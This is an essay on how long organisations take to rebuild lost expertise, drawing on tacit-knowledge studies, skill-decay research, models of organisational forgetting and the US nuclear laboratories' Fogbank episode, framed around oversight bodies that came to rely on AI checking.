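# How long lost institutional and technical expertise takes to rebuild

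## What has to be rebuilt when an organisation loses expertise?

Organisational forgetting is the loss over time of what an organisation has learned from experience. It happens when experienced people retire or leave, when a kind of work stops for some years, or when a machine takes over the work and the staff who used to do it get out of practice. This last process is called deskilling, and it can happen even if nobody leaves.

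How long expertise takes to rebuild matters a good deal for oversight bodies, such as regulators, auditors, inspectorates and courts, that check the conduct of others. Suppose one of them has let AI systems do most of its checking for some years, then finds that it cannot trust their results and that its own staff can no longer do the work unaided. If the staff could regain their competence in three months, the episode would be an expensive embarrassment. If they needed ten years, whoever the body oversees would go largely unchecked for much of that time. Estimating the recovery time requires some idea of what the organisation has lost, much of which was probably never written down.

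### What the instructions leave out

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995), quoted in *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007), defines explicit and tacit knowledge. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can store it, copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge has not been put into that form, and perhaps cannot be. People hold it in practice and judgement, and usually learn it by working alongside someone who has it. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, remarked that "we can know more than we can tell" (quoted in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, Dennis, 2013).

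The classic study of the difference concerns a laser. Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a carbon dioxide laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. Nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. It became known as the transversely excited atmospheric (TEA) laser. Its designers sent a very short electrical pulse across the gas instead of along it, so an arc had no time to form. The laser was small and cheap (perhaps £500 to £2,000, mostly for mirrors and measuring equipment), and many physicists wanted one.

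In the summer of 1971 the sociologist Harry Collins found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their members, looked at the apparatus, and later conducted interviews at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain. The laser suited his purpose because a working one produced a beam that could make the laboratory wall smoke, so nobody could argue about whether a laboratory had succeeded.

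In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) reported that nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Outside the laboratory that invented it, those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that already had one running. Of the twelve transfers he traced, four involved somebody moving to work at another laboratory for a time. Learning from a go-between did not work either, and he knew of two failed attempts in which the teacher "had all the particulars" but had never built a laser. Yet anybody who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

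The written instructions were inadequate partly because of secrecy. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article always contained enough to show that its authors had done the work, but never enough to let anyone else do it. Later articles were more open, and one gave scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making the cutting tool. Even so, the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors to ask whether the tolerances were right.

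Even an author who withholds nothing can leave out a necessary detail without knowing that it matters. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave the example of a laser built from a circuit diagram. The diagram was correct but did not specify how long the wires should be, so someone working from it would naturally put the big, heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, its inductance was too high, and the laser would not work. Someone who had visited a working laser had seen a metal frame holding the capacitor up close to the electrode, and built a frame too.

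One British laboratory made the opposite mistake, because it did not know that the precision of the electrodes' shape hardly mattered. It had received a set of equations for the shape, along with the impression that it had to be very exact, and could not manage to machine the electrodes. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins put the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000.

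Collins's study covers only a dozen laboratories and one device, so its findings may not generalise far. He thought the case untypical, and probably unusually good for his argument, because the field was so new that few of the scientists had learned its craft as students. He also allowed that someone might reinvent the laser without contact with anyone who had built one. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version. Reinvention is therefore possible, and it may be the only option for an organisation whose experts have all gone, but it is much less predictable than working with an experienced builder.

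A later case comes closer to giving a timetable. A crystal's quality factor indicates how slowly it stops ringing once set vibrating, and for about twenty years a group at Moscow State University had reported far higher values for sapphire than anybody in the West could measure. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows a Glasgow team that matched them in June 1999. The team had spent a week in Moscow the previous summer. A Russian physicist then worked in Glasgow for a week without success, and succeeded during another week there the following year. From him the team learned to hang the crystal on a very short loop of fine silk thread instead of piano wire, and to grease the thread by running it behind an ear. They also learned to be more patient, because he would keep changing tiny details for days, whereas they used to accept a reading after a morning of identical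 results.

Collins divides the knowledge that passes between people in this way into five kinds: tricks that someone conceals, details that neither side mentions because each is attending to something else, things that people can only show each other, habits whose importance nobody has recognised, and abilities that people have without knowing how, such as speaking their own language. People can make much of this knowledge explicit once somebody notices it. They can also build it into equipment. Dennis gives the example of PCR, the standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine instead, and presumably most of them would have no such technician if the machine were no longer available.

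### The parts of a capability

Skill is only part of what an organisation needs. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes a nuclear weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. For most organisations a plainer list will do:

- individual skill
- teams and their routines
- equipment and the suppliers behind it
- records
- people able to teach
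- the authority to act

An organisation can lose any one of these and keep the rest. Suppose a tax inspectorate checks the prices big companies charge their own foreign subsidiaries, since a company can shift profit to a low-tax country by setting those prices wrongly. For six years a program has picked out the suspicious accounts, and the auditors have stopped reading ledgers themselves. The auditors still work there, but they have lost their individual skill.

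Suppose instead that the auditors keep their skills but a reorganisation scatters them over nine regional offices. Each of them can still read a ledger, but nobody is sure any more when to bring in the valuation specialist or who warns the lawyers, because the team that did these things by habit no longer exists. Collins later argued that an important kind of tacit knowledge belongs to the collective rather than to any individual, as Taber explains in a review of Collins's *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*. Collins had whole societies in mind, but a good audit team seems to be a small instance of the same thing.

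The inspectorate can lose equipment it depends on even if all its staff stay. For example, it may compare prices against a commercial database, and the firm that sells the database may close. The loss of records is harder to notice. If a new filing system keeps the decisions but not the working papers, an auditor ten years later can see that her predecessor accepted a price but cannot find out why.

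Organisations can easily overlook the need for people who can teach, because doing the work and teaching it are different abilities. If the two senior auditors who trained every recruit retire, audits continue as before that year and probably the next, and the loss shows only when new recruits arrive. The organisation also needs legal authority. If the legislature repeals the power to demand a subsidiary's books, even competent inspectors cannot open a case.

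Polaroid's instant film shows that people who know the work may still have to develop a new process if they can't get the original materials. Production stopped in June 2008, according to Make's *The Impossible Project* (2009). A group that included former employees bought production machinery that December and leased the old factory at Enschede in the Netherlands, but they did not get the intellectual property, as EMULSIVE's *Squaring the circle* recounts. They also could not get the original chemicals, and The National's *Back in a flash* describes a year in the laboratory developing new manufacturing processes. By March 2010, some fifteen months after buying the machines, they were making film again by a different process, as Michigan Public (2010) reported.

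If the inspectorate can repair several parts at once, rebuilding takes as long as the slowest repair, but when one repair has to wait for another, their times add up. For example, if nobody is left who can teach, somebody must relearn the work and then learn to train others before the recruits can begin.

### Two measures of rebuilding time

Rebuilding time can be measured in two ways, both starting from the decision to rebuild. Time to first output ends with the first acceptable product or judgement. Time to former performance ends when the organisation works as well, and as much, as it did before the loss. The tax inspectorate might reach first output when one unaided audit survives an appeal, but it could then take many more years for its auditors to complete as many audits a year as before, and to the same standard.

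The United States took roughly five years to produce its first new plutonium-238 after it began working to resume production. Plutonium-238 gives off heat as it decays, and NASA uses that heat to power instruments on deep-space missions. The Savannah River Plant in South Carolina stopped making it in the late 1980s. *History of Pu-238 Production Restart Efforts* dates the start of the effort to resume production to the early 2010s, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2015) announced the first 50 grams in December 2015.

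Full production was another matter. Soon after the announcement, Space.com's *Full-Scale Production of Plutonium Spacecraft Fuel Still Years Away* gave the plan as 400 to 500 grams a year in 2019, with full scale to follow. The largest shipment that NASA could report more than a decade after the restart was half a kilogram, and the target of 1.5 kilograms a year lay in 2026. Even if Oak Ridge met that date, the time to former performance comes to something like fifteen years, three times the other figure. (Strictly, 1.5 kilograms reflects what NASA needs and not what Savannah River used to make, so it only stands in for former performance.)

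The first output can also make later work look harder than it is. Collins proposed that experimenters publish how much effort a result took, and drafted an example note. In the note, the first success takes 17 months and about 165 day-long runs, while a new sample now takes about seven two-hour runs. The numbers are only an illustration, but they fit the general experience that a thing is much harder the first time.

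Which measure matters depends on what the organisation needs. For an oversight body with one urgent case, it is the time to first output. A single good judgement is not enough if the body has to handle thousands of cases a year.

### Why the cases need careful reading

Published recovery times probably run long, because researchers and journalists study slow or failed recoveries, where there is something to explain, rather than quick ones. But averages of completion times also leave out attempts that were abandoned, which makes recovery look faster than it is. One British group told Collins that it had built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to work, and had given up.

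The measured rebuilding time also depends on which events mark the start and the end. The United States took nearly thirty years to make plutonium-238 again if one counts from the closure of Savannah River, but for most of that time nobody was trying. The end date can vary too, since Scientific American had reported small test quantities from Oak Ridge before the 50 grams. The sapphire measurement took twenty years if one counts from the first Russian results, about one year from the first Glasgow visit to Moscow, and three weeks if one counts only the time the two groups spent working together. Each of these figures is correct, so comparisons between cases have to start from the same kind of event.

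It is hardest to judge whether lost knowledge caused the delay at all. When the new Livermore laboratory's first two nuclear tests failed in the 1950s, its designers lacked experience, but Dennis points out that they were also trying unfamiliar designs and materials. The first results of the Polaroid revival fell below expectations, according to EMULSIVE, but the workers were making a new film from new chemicals, and would have needed the year in the laboratory even if they had remembered the old recipe perfectly. Bad management can also look like lost expertise from outside. If the tax inspectorate goes through three directors and a hiring freeze while its auditors are relearning their trade, a slow recovery is weak evidence of how long the trade takes to learn.

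## How fast does unused know-how fade, and how fast does it come back?

Psychologists have measured forgetting in individuals for well over a century, and economists have measured it in firms since about 1990. Psychologists train people in a task, make them stop, and test them later. Economists track how many hours a firm needs to build each ship or aircraft, and use the changes to estimate how much its past experience still helps. Both methods provide more evidence about how fast know-how fades than about how fast it returns, but together they give rough figures for each.

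### What individuals lose

Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, pooled 189 results from 53 articles about people who had learned a skill and then neither used nor practised it. They expressed the loss as an effect size, d, the change in average performance divided by its standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people differ). Straight after training, d was practically zero (−0.01), but after more than a year without use it was −1.4. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person then performed worse than about 92% of people who had just finished training.

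People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on artificial tasks such as mazes than on natural ones such as typing. They also lost more when the test measured accuracy than when it measured speed, although an earlier review of astronauts' motor skills had found the opposite. People can rehearse cognitive tasks in their heads, but Arthur and colleagues left out studies in which they did, because rehearsal is a form of practice. An auditor who still thinks through difficult accounts may therefore lose less skill than the average.

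A later meta-analysis, *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, also found more decay after longer gaps and on tasks with greater cognitive demands. It found more decay on "closed-loop" tasks, which have a fixed sequence of steps (a preflight check, for example), than on "open-loop" tasks such as problem solving. It is hard to predict from this how fast the skills of an oversight body's staff fade, because their work is cognitive, which should speed decay, but much of it is open-ended, which should slow it.

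*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), the largest review, covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills with a physical component. Performance fell by about 0.08 standard deviations a month on measures of accuracy and 0.06 on measures of speed. People had lost half of what they gained in training after about six and a half months on measures of accuracy, 13 months on measures of speed, and 11 months on measures that combined the two.

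Experienced professionals probably do better than this. In the 1998 review, 88% of the results came from laboratory studies, where people typically learn a task only to a set standard. Arthur and colleagues describe overlearning, which means practising beyond the point of first proficiency, as apparently the most important influence on retention, and someone who has done a job for twenty years has practised far beyond that point. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* notes that most studies of skill retention in health workers also tested novices or recent graduates. Their skills in defibrillation and emergency airway management declined within four to six months of training, while skill at inserting dialysis catheters held up for a year. The findings also conflicted. In one study surgical trainees had completely lost their skill at a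 simulated shoulder procedure after six months, while in another anaesthetists kept 80% of their airway skills.

A person who fails a test after a long break can usually relearn the material faster than they first learned it. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed this in 1885 by memorising lists of nonsense syllables and relearning them after various delays. He called the time he saved "savings". After a month, relearning a list still took him about a fifth less time than learning it had, even though nonsense syllables must be among the easiest things to forget. Relearning can also begin during the test. If people perform a task ten times in a retention test, the later attempts may already be better than the first, in which case an average over all ten will understate how much they had forgotten. *Procedural skill retention and decay* warns researchers to separate forgetting from relearning for this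 reason.

Because people relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, a test on the first day back will exaggerate how long recovery will take. The size of this saving is much less certain for complicated professional work. The figure of a fifth comes from one man relearning syllables, so it would be rash to apply it to tax auditors.

### The experience stock of an organisation

For a whole firm, economists usually track a single quantity, the stock of experience. The standard model, which Argote, Beckman and Epple introduced in 1990, has two equations:

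K(t) = rK(t−1) + q(t−1)

L(t) = A × K(t)^(−b)

In the first equation, K(t) is the stock of experience at the start of month t, counted in units of whatever the firm makes, and q(t−1) is the previous month's output. The retention rate, r, is the share of the stock that still counts a month later. If r is 1, the firm forgets nothing, and K is its total past output. If r is 0.9, a ship finished last month counts as 1, and a ship finished a year earlier counts as about 0.28.

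In the second equation, L(t) is the labour needed for one unit, and the constant A is the labour needed when K is 1. The exponent b determines how steeply labour falls as experience grows. When b is 0.322, doubling the stock of experience cuts the labour per unit by 20%, since 2^(−0.322) is 0.8.

Argote, Beckman and Epple fitted the model to records from American yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships of the Second World War. They estimated that a yard kept about 75% of its experience from one month to the next. At that rate, a yard that stopped work would have about 3% left after a year. Darr, Argote and Epple then studied 36 pizza stores belonging to ten franchise groups and found that knowledge faded much faster there. *Organizational Forgetting in Higher Education* (Sune and Fernandez, 2009) reports that a store kept 47.4% of its knowledge over a month.

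Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* uses unusually detailed data on the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, an airliner built between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed gave him the direct labour hours for each of the 250 aircraft, and he could use the figures for 238. Output ranged from 4 to 42 aircraft a year. The hours per aircraft fell as expected until number 112, which took 226,000 hours, about a sixth of what the first took. They then rose with output as production recovered, and peaked when output did.

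An ordinary learning curve, in which experience only accumulates, cannot produce that rise. Benkard found that forgetting accounted for it and that none of the other explanations he tested did, including a strike in 1977, the cost of changing the rate of production, and the prices of materials. His preferred estimate of r was 0.96 a month, which means about 61% of the stock of experience would survive a year.

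| Setting | Share kept after one month | Share left after a year with no output |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza stores | 47% | about 0.01% |
| Liberty ships, 1990 estimate | about 75% | about 3% |
| Liberty ships, Thompson's estimate | about 95% | about 54% |
| L-1011 airliner | 96% | 61% |

(The last column simply multiplies the monthly rate by itself twelve times.)

Part of the spread must come from differences in the work and the workers. Pizza stores presumably change their staff far more often than aircraft factories do. Benkard also notes that aircraft makers avoid changing a production process once it is running, to keep the experience they have. Still, Lockheed's retention is surprisingly high given its union contract, which let senior workers move into vacant jobs and, during layoffs, displace junior ones. A single vacancy could put as many as ten people into work that was new to them.

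But part of the spread comes from the method. Peter Thompson reexamined the Liberty shipyards in 2007 and estimated that they lost roughly 5% of their know-how a month, instead of 25%. Both figures describe the same shipyards, so the industry can't explain the difference. Benkard explains that such estimates are fragile because, when output is steady, a firm that learns at 20% and forgets nothing looks much like one that learns at 25% and forgets 5%. Researchers can tell the two apart only if output rises and falls, and they can then mistake anything else that changes with output for forgetting. Thompson's figure is close to Benkard's, which is some reason to prefer the slower rates for heavy manufacturing.

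### A three-year gap

Suppose a factory with Benkard's retention rate of 0.96 has made the same number of aircraft every month for many years. Each month it loses 4% of its stock of experience and adds one month's output. The stock therefore settles at 25 months' worth of output, because 4% of that equals the one month's output being added.

The factory then makes nothing for three years. The stock shrinks by 4% a month, so 23% of it remains after 36 months (0.96^36 = 0.23). With b at 0.322, each aircraft takes about 1.61 times as much labour on reopening as it did before the shutdown (0.23^(−0.322) = 1.61).

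If the factory goes straight back to its old output, the stock starts 77% below its old level, and this shortfall shrinks by 4% a month. After a year, each aircraft still takes about 23% more labour than before the gap. Labour per aircraft comes within 10% of its old level after about 27 months, when the stock is back to 74% of its old level.

This answer depends heavily on the choice of b. The textbook value for aircraft is 0.322, from the old finding that inputs fall by 20% with every doubling of cumulative output. Benkard estimated 0.63, because learning has to be steeper to produce the same fall in hours if experience is also being lost. With 0.63, labour on reopening is about two and a half times its old level, and recovery takes 42 months. That is arguably the better figure for an aircraft factory, since Benkard estimated b and the rate of forgetting together.

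Going straight back to the old output also takes 61% more labour at the start, which a public body would seldom get. With only its old workforce, the factory makes 62% as many aircraft in the first month, and making fewer aircraft means it gains experience more slowly. With b back at 0.322, labour per aircraft takes nearly four years to come within 10% of its old level, instead of 27 months. This case is probably more realistic for a regulator with a fixed budget.

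In the model, the length of the gap has little effect on recovery time. After ten years without production, the first aircraft would take nearly five times the old amount of labour, but recovery would take about 33 months, only six months longer than after a three-year gap. Most of the factory's know-how came from the previous few years of production, so it can be replaced in a few years of work at the old rate. For the same reason, firms that forget quickly also recover quickly. At the 1990 rate for Liberty ships, a yard would be back within 10% of its old labour per ship after about five months. But the first ship would need 28 times the usual labour, which is hard to believe and suggests that the rate shouldn't be applied to a three-year gap.

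The model is probably least reliable for long gaps, and too optimistic about them. Benkard's factory never closed during the years he studied, so a three-year stoppage goes well beyond his data. The model assumes that the factory can start again on the day it chooses, with suppliers, equipment and somebody to show recruits what to do. It also assumes that the factory learns as readily from its first aircraft after the gap as it did from those before. If the last people able to teach retire in year six, nothing in either equation changes. (Models with a tipping point, beyond which recovery becomes much slower, are one way to represent such a loss.)

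Another assumption is that the factory goes back to making the same product. Lockheed introduced a shorter version of its airliner in 1978, and Benkard estimated that experience with the earlier versions counted for only about 70% on the new one. The first of the new aircraft took about 25% more labour than an old one would have. When an inspectorate returns to its work after five years, the law and the companies it inspects will often have changed more than the airliner did.

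Labour per unit also doesn't measure the quality of the work. An aircraft that took too many hours to build can still fly, and flight tests will catch many of the mistakes. But if an inexperienced auditor approves bad accounts, the case looks as complete as any other and may even have taken less time.

### People who forget and people who leave

A firm loses experience both when staff get out of practice and when they leave, and economists cannot tell from firm-level data how much each contributes. In *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, David and Brachet (2011) separated the two using Mississippi ambulance records that identified the paramedic on each of about 613,000 runs to car crashes, falls, gunshot wounds and other injuries between 1991 and 2005. They used the whole period to add up each paramedic's experience, and measured performance from 2001 onwards by the time between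 the alert and the patient's arrival at hospital, which averaged 36 minutes.

Ambulance work suited the study because dispatchers send a crew that is near and available, so the most experienced paramedics don't get systematically easier or harder cases. David and Brachet found hardly any link between a paramedic's experience and the kind of patient or accident they were sent to.

An ambulance company kept about 70% of its experience from one quarter to the next, so only about 25% remained after a year. David and Brachet found that the experience of paramedics who had stayed kept 77% of its value over a quarter, compared with 37% for those who had left. Some of the leavers' knowledge presumably remained with their colleagues and in the company's routines. Turnover accounted for about 62% of the forgetting, and the fading of individual skill accounted for the other 38%.

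These are losses of experience, and performance fell much less. A paramedic with 50% more experience finished about 40 seconds faster, or about 2% of a 36-minute run. An ambulance company could therefore lose much of its accumulated experience without becoming much slower.

The study also casts doubt on an earlier result. Argote, Beckman and Epple had found no effect of turnover on productivity in the shipyards, and suggested that the way the yards were organised had protected them. But like other early researchers, they had only hiring and separation rates, which are the same whether an employer loses a veteran or a beginner. When David and Brachet included these rates in their own analysis and allowed for differences between areas, the rates showed almost no effect, even though turnover was causing most of the forgetting. The shipyard result is therefore only weak evidence that losing people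 does no harm.

The remedy for lost expertise depends on how it was lost. An organisation that is losing people can offer better pay or safer conditions, while one whose staff are getting out of practice needs refresher training and shorter breaks between uses of the skill. David and Brachet found that each extra day since a paramedic's last injury case made the next run about one second longer. Experience with medical emergencies such as strokes had no clear effect on how fast paramedics handled injuries. The two remedies can conflict, because flexible schedules may persuade paramedics to stay but strict ones are better at preventing long breaks.

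The difference matters again when the organisation tries to rebuild. Two tax inspectorates might each have 23% of their old stock of experience. In one, the same auditors are still there but have not read a ledger for three years because a program does it. In the other, recruits have replaced most of the auditors. The equations give both the same recovery time, but the auditors in the first inspectorate are relearning and should benefit from savings, while the recruits in the second are learning for the first time and will need someone to teach them.

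Sune and Fernandez held 52 interviews about 33 staff changes in the management department of a Spanish university. On average, interviewees thought that a new lecturer needed at least three semesters to reach an expert's level in a course, and that preparing each class took four times as long as usual in the first semester. These estimates were made from memory and cover only one department. Courses lost less know-how when they had standard materials and written procedures, and more when each lecturer had specialised in a different part. Courses that lost their coordinator, who usually knew the most about how everything fitted together, took much longer to settle down.

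## How long did nuclear weapons laboratories take to recover lost knowledge?

A model that treats experience as a single stock cannot show which knowledge an organisation has lost, or who would have to relearn it. The records on the American nuclear weapons laboratories are more detailed, because social scientists have interviewed their staff at length and government auditors have examined their failures. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992. Since then the laboratories have had to certify every year, without nuclear testing, that the existing weapons would still work, though the government has kept some readiness to resume tests. The laboratories and the factories that supply them have also had to remake parts that nobody had made for years.

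### Could the bomb be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in 1995 that the tacit knowledge needed to design and build a nuclear weapon might not survive disarmament, although the physics in textbooks would. They therefore considered it largely wrong to say that nobody can uninvent the bomb, as people who doubt that disarmament could last often do.

Much of Mackenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the history of national weapons programmes, which they summarised for newspaper readers that August. The physicists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme, had expected design to be the easy part. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they describe how the future Nobel laureate Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many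 of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of an American bomb design, and Soviet designers set out to copy it. Although they had some of the best physicists in Europe and top priority from Stalin, they took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

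Missing skill can't explain all of those four years, because the Soviet Union also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge. Britain also tried to copy the American bomb, but took longer than the Manhattan Project and ended up with a significantly different design. This is good evidence that a description is not enough to reproduce a bomb. But it fits slightly less well with the idea that people carry the knowledge with them, since several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. Perhaps each of them had seen only part of the work.

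MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed weapons designers at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore. By then the laboratories had put much of their knowledge into computer programs, some of them up to a million lines long, but the designers insisted that the programs still required human judgement. MacKenzie and Spinardi estimated that the country had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers, and that the number was falling fast. Ten years later Linton Brooks, then head of the agency that runs the laboratories, told Slate for *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing* that everyone still there who had taken a weapon from concept to deployment would fit in one bus. Most of them were already eligible to retire.

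(Designers have an obvious interest in saying that a computer cannot replace them. They may still be right, but it would be better to have evidence from somebody who had tried to do the work without them.)

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from the history and the interviews that if design stops and the designers have nobody to teach, their tacit knowledge dies with them. After a gap of a couple of generations, a country that wanted the weapons again would have the documents but would partly have to reinvent what they describe. The weapons would then have been uninvented in "an important (though qualified) sense". MacKenzie and Spinardi thought a test ban alone could cause some of the same loss, even in a country that kept its weapons.

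As one qualification, the researchers said that nothing in their research ruled out someone making a crude device reasonably quickly by taking shortcuts. Their argument is therefore mostly about how long it takes to regain former performance, and much less about how long it takes to produce a first device.

The historical cases also all involve countries developing nuclear weapons for the first time. A country that had once had the weapons would start with its old records, probably some of its old buildings, and the knowledge that its designs had worked. It might recover faster than the Soviet Union learned, or its records might prove as inadequate as the written sources on the lasers Collins studied. Nobody knows, because no country has yet tried to restart after a gap of two generations.

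### How the laboratories changed after testing stopped

In 2007 Benjamin Sims, a sociologist at Los Alamos, replied to MacKenzie and Spinardi. He agreed that the laboratories had lost some knowledge, but thought that by focusing on designers they had missed much of a laboratory's knowledge, because knowledge of a weapon is spread over many specialties and each designer has only part of it. Specialists therefore need what Sims called transactional knowledge, or knowing how to work with other specialists whose tacit knowledge they do not share.

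An engineer needs to know what to ask a designer, how far to trust a quick answer, and which of her own small changes would create six months of work for him, even though she doesn't need to be able to do his calculations. She learns this by working on projects with designers, and the knowledge fades when there are no such projects, even if she and the designers all stay in their jobs and remain good at them. They are unlikely to notice the loss until they have to work together again.

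According to Sims, designers and engineers at the laboratories had lost some of this knowledge and relearned it when a later design project brought them back together. Meanwhile, the laboratories had adopted new practices, particularly large computer simulations and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion, and the people using them developed new tacit knowledge. Laboratory staff in 2007 knew different things from staff in 1987, and it is hard to say whether they knew less overall.

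Sims disagrees with MacKenzie and Spinardi less than it might seem, because their 1995 conclusion was conditional and the condition was never met. The laboratories received several billion dollars a year for the new programme, kept recruiting, and still had older designers to teach the recruits. What happened at Los Alamos is good evidence that an organisation with money, staff and real work can replace much of the expertise it loses, but it is very little evidence about an organisation that has closed.

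Recovery is also hard to judge. Collins could tell whether a laser worked by pointing it at a wall. A weapons designer trained since 1992 has never seen one of her designs tested, so nobody can show directly that her judgement is as good as her teachers'. Comparing her predictions with old tests is very useful, but those tests were of other people's designs. An oversight body whose staff had relearned their work might face the same difficulty if it had no independent way to tell good judgements from bad.

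The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson looked at how the laboratories train new designers. He divided their history into charismatic, routine and virtual periods, though he admitted that the division was schematic. Gusterson (2005) argued that over that history training had become "more lengthy and formalized", the laboratories had codified their knowledge more carefully, and individual contributions had become more anonymous. He gave the end of testing as one cause, but the science had also advanced, and the laboratories had grown and matured as institutions, so training would presumably have lengthened somewhat even if testing had continued.

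Longer training has mixed effects on recovery. A laboratory that codifies what it knows can teach recruits more after its experts have gone. But each recruit takes longer to become useful, and the experts spend more of their time teaching while they are still there.

The laboratories can also recruit few people who already know the work. Gibson (2026) points out in *Transforming learning*, an article in a Los Alamos magazine, that nobody majors in nuclear weapons at college. Students can learn nuclear physics and engineering, but the laboratory can teach the rest only in a secure environment, to employees with security clearances. A software company that loses its engineers can hire from a competitor, but Los Alamos has almost nowhere to hire from except Livermore. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the federal agency in charge of both laboratories, lost staff in 2025 and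 2026 and presumably has a similar problem replacing some of its specialists.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a warhead on the US Navy's Trident submarine missiles. Its composition and function are classified, but its timeline is public, which makes it one of the best documented cases of an organisation trying to recover a lost process.

Workers at the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank in the 1970s and 1980s. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production and dismantle the factory, leaving only a pilot plant that could make small quantities for tests. The decision was reasonable enough, since the government had no plans at the time to refurbish the W76.

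By 2000 there was such a plan, and the NNSA needed Fogbank again. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the NNSA had kept few records of the process, almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left, and the factory no longer existed. In the terms used for the tax inspectorate, the NNSA had lost its records, skilled people, teachers and equipment, but kept the authority to act.

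The NNSA understood this well, and listed Fogbank among the programme's highest risks from the start. It decided that two years of trial production would be enough to relearn the process, and planned to open a new factory in March 2005 to allow for them. Staff would meanwhile practise in the pilot plant. The agency also considered replacing Fogbank with a material that was cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea in 2000, partly because it was confident that it could make Fogbank again, having done so before. (A review of its previous refurbishment, of the W87 warhead, warned that this kind of assumption is often wrong.)

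Practice in the pilot plant stopped in 2003, when the NNSA moved the money to other weapons. It resumed in 2004, and the staff discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. GAO thought they would have learned more by doing all the work originally planned. The factory then opened about a year late, which left one year for relearning instead of two.

In March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches of Fogbank. The first refurbished warhead was due that September, so the agency launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which gave the material priority at the laboratories and factories. The effort did not keep the warhead on schedule, and the agency delayed it by a year. The agency also reconsidered using a substitute material, an idea it had dropped seven years earlier.

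According to the NNSA itself, production succeeded in the spring of 2008. That August, Arms Control Wonk's *W76 LEP Back on Track* (2008) relayed news that Y-12 had finished its first set of refurbished parts after a delay of more than a year. GAO dates the completion of the first refurbished warhead to September 2008.

In February 2009 the NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted the first warhead into the stockpile, but that date is open to argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported in May that the Navy had received no warheads and that the first was in pieces at the Pantex assembly plant in Texas, waiting for a part. An NNSA spokesman said a federal council had accepted the final design, which technically made the warhead part of the stockpile. He said that Fogbank was by then no longer the obstacle and that the remaining concern was possible minor defects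 in another component. The agency expected to deliver the first batch late that year, about two years behind schedule.

The NNSA took about eight years, from 2000 to the spring of 2008, to produce its first new Fogbank. For most of that time it had no factory in which to make the material. Counting from the factory's opening in about March 2006, it took two years.

The delay cost $69 million. The agency spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing the substitute, and $24 million on keeping Pantex on standby for a year, which included maintaining the skills of the technicians who would assemble the warheads.

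### Lost knowledge or poor management?

The NNSA denied that it had lost the recipe for FOGBANK. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency said it had faced the usual difficulties of setting up complicated production from scratch, and that the retirement of experienced staff had "further complicated the task".

This is a weaker denial than it looks, because an agency can keep a recipe and still lose the ability to follow it. The denial does conflict with GAO's finding that few records existed. Los Alamos, an NNSA laboratory, also published an article that year titled "Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained".

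Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* highlights the Los Alamos article and sums up its explanation as "It's the impurity, stupid!" Old records can easily omit an impurity if the people who wrote them did not know it mattered, much as the circuit diagram for Collins's laser omitted the length of the wires.

If that is what happened, keeping the old staff might have helped less than one would expect, because they couldn't have explained something they never knew. They might have noticed that the new material looked or behaved differently, which would have been useful, but somebody would still have had to work out why. Continuous production might have been better protection, because a change in one ingredient would have shown up as a sudden change in the product.

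Nuclear Watch, which campaigns for disarmament, drew a different lesson from the article, arguing that solving the problem had required only some emphasis on restarting production. The Arms Control Association also blamed mismanagement, citing an unrealistic timetable, disagreements over safety procedures and poor oversight.

People on both sides had reasons to prefer their own explanation. Supporters of a proposed new warhead had used the Fogbank trouble to argue that the old weapons would become impossible to maintain. Many arms control advocates worried that a loss of expertise could become an excuse to resume nuclear testing. The NNSA had to ask Congress for money and presumably did not want to appear to have lost knowledge. The outside experts interviewed by the Los Angeles Times also disagreed. Philip Coyle, a former deputy director of Livermore, said "we forgot how to make fogbank",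 while the Stanford physicist Sidney Drell said that most people would call the scientific programme for maintaining the stockpile a terrific success.
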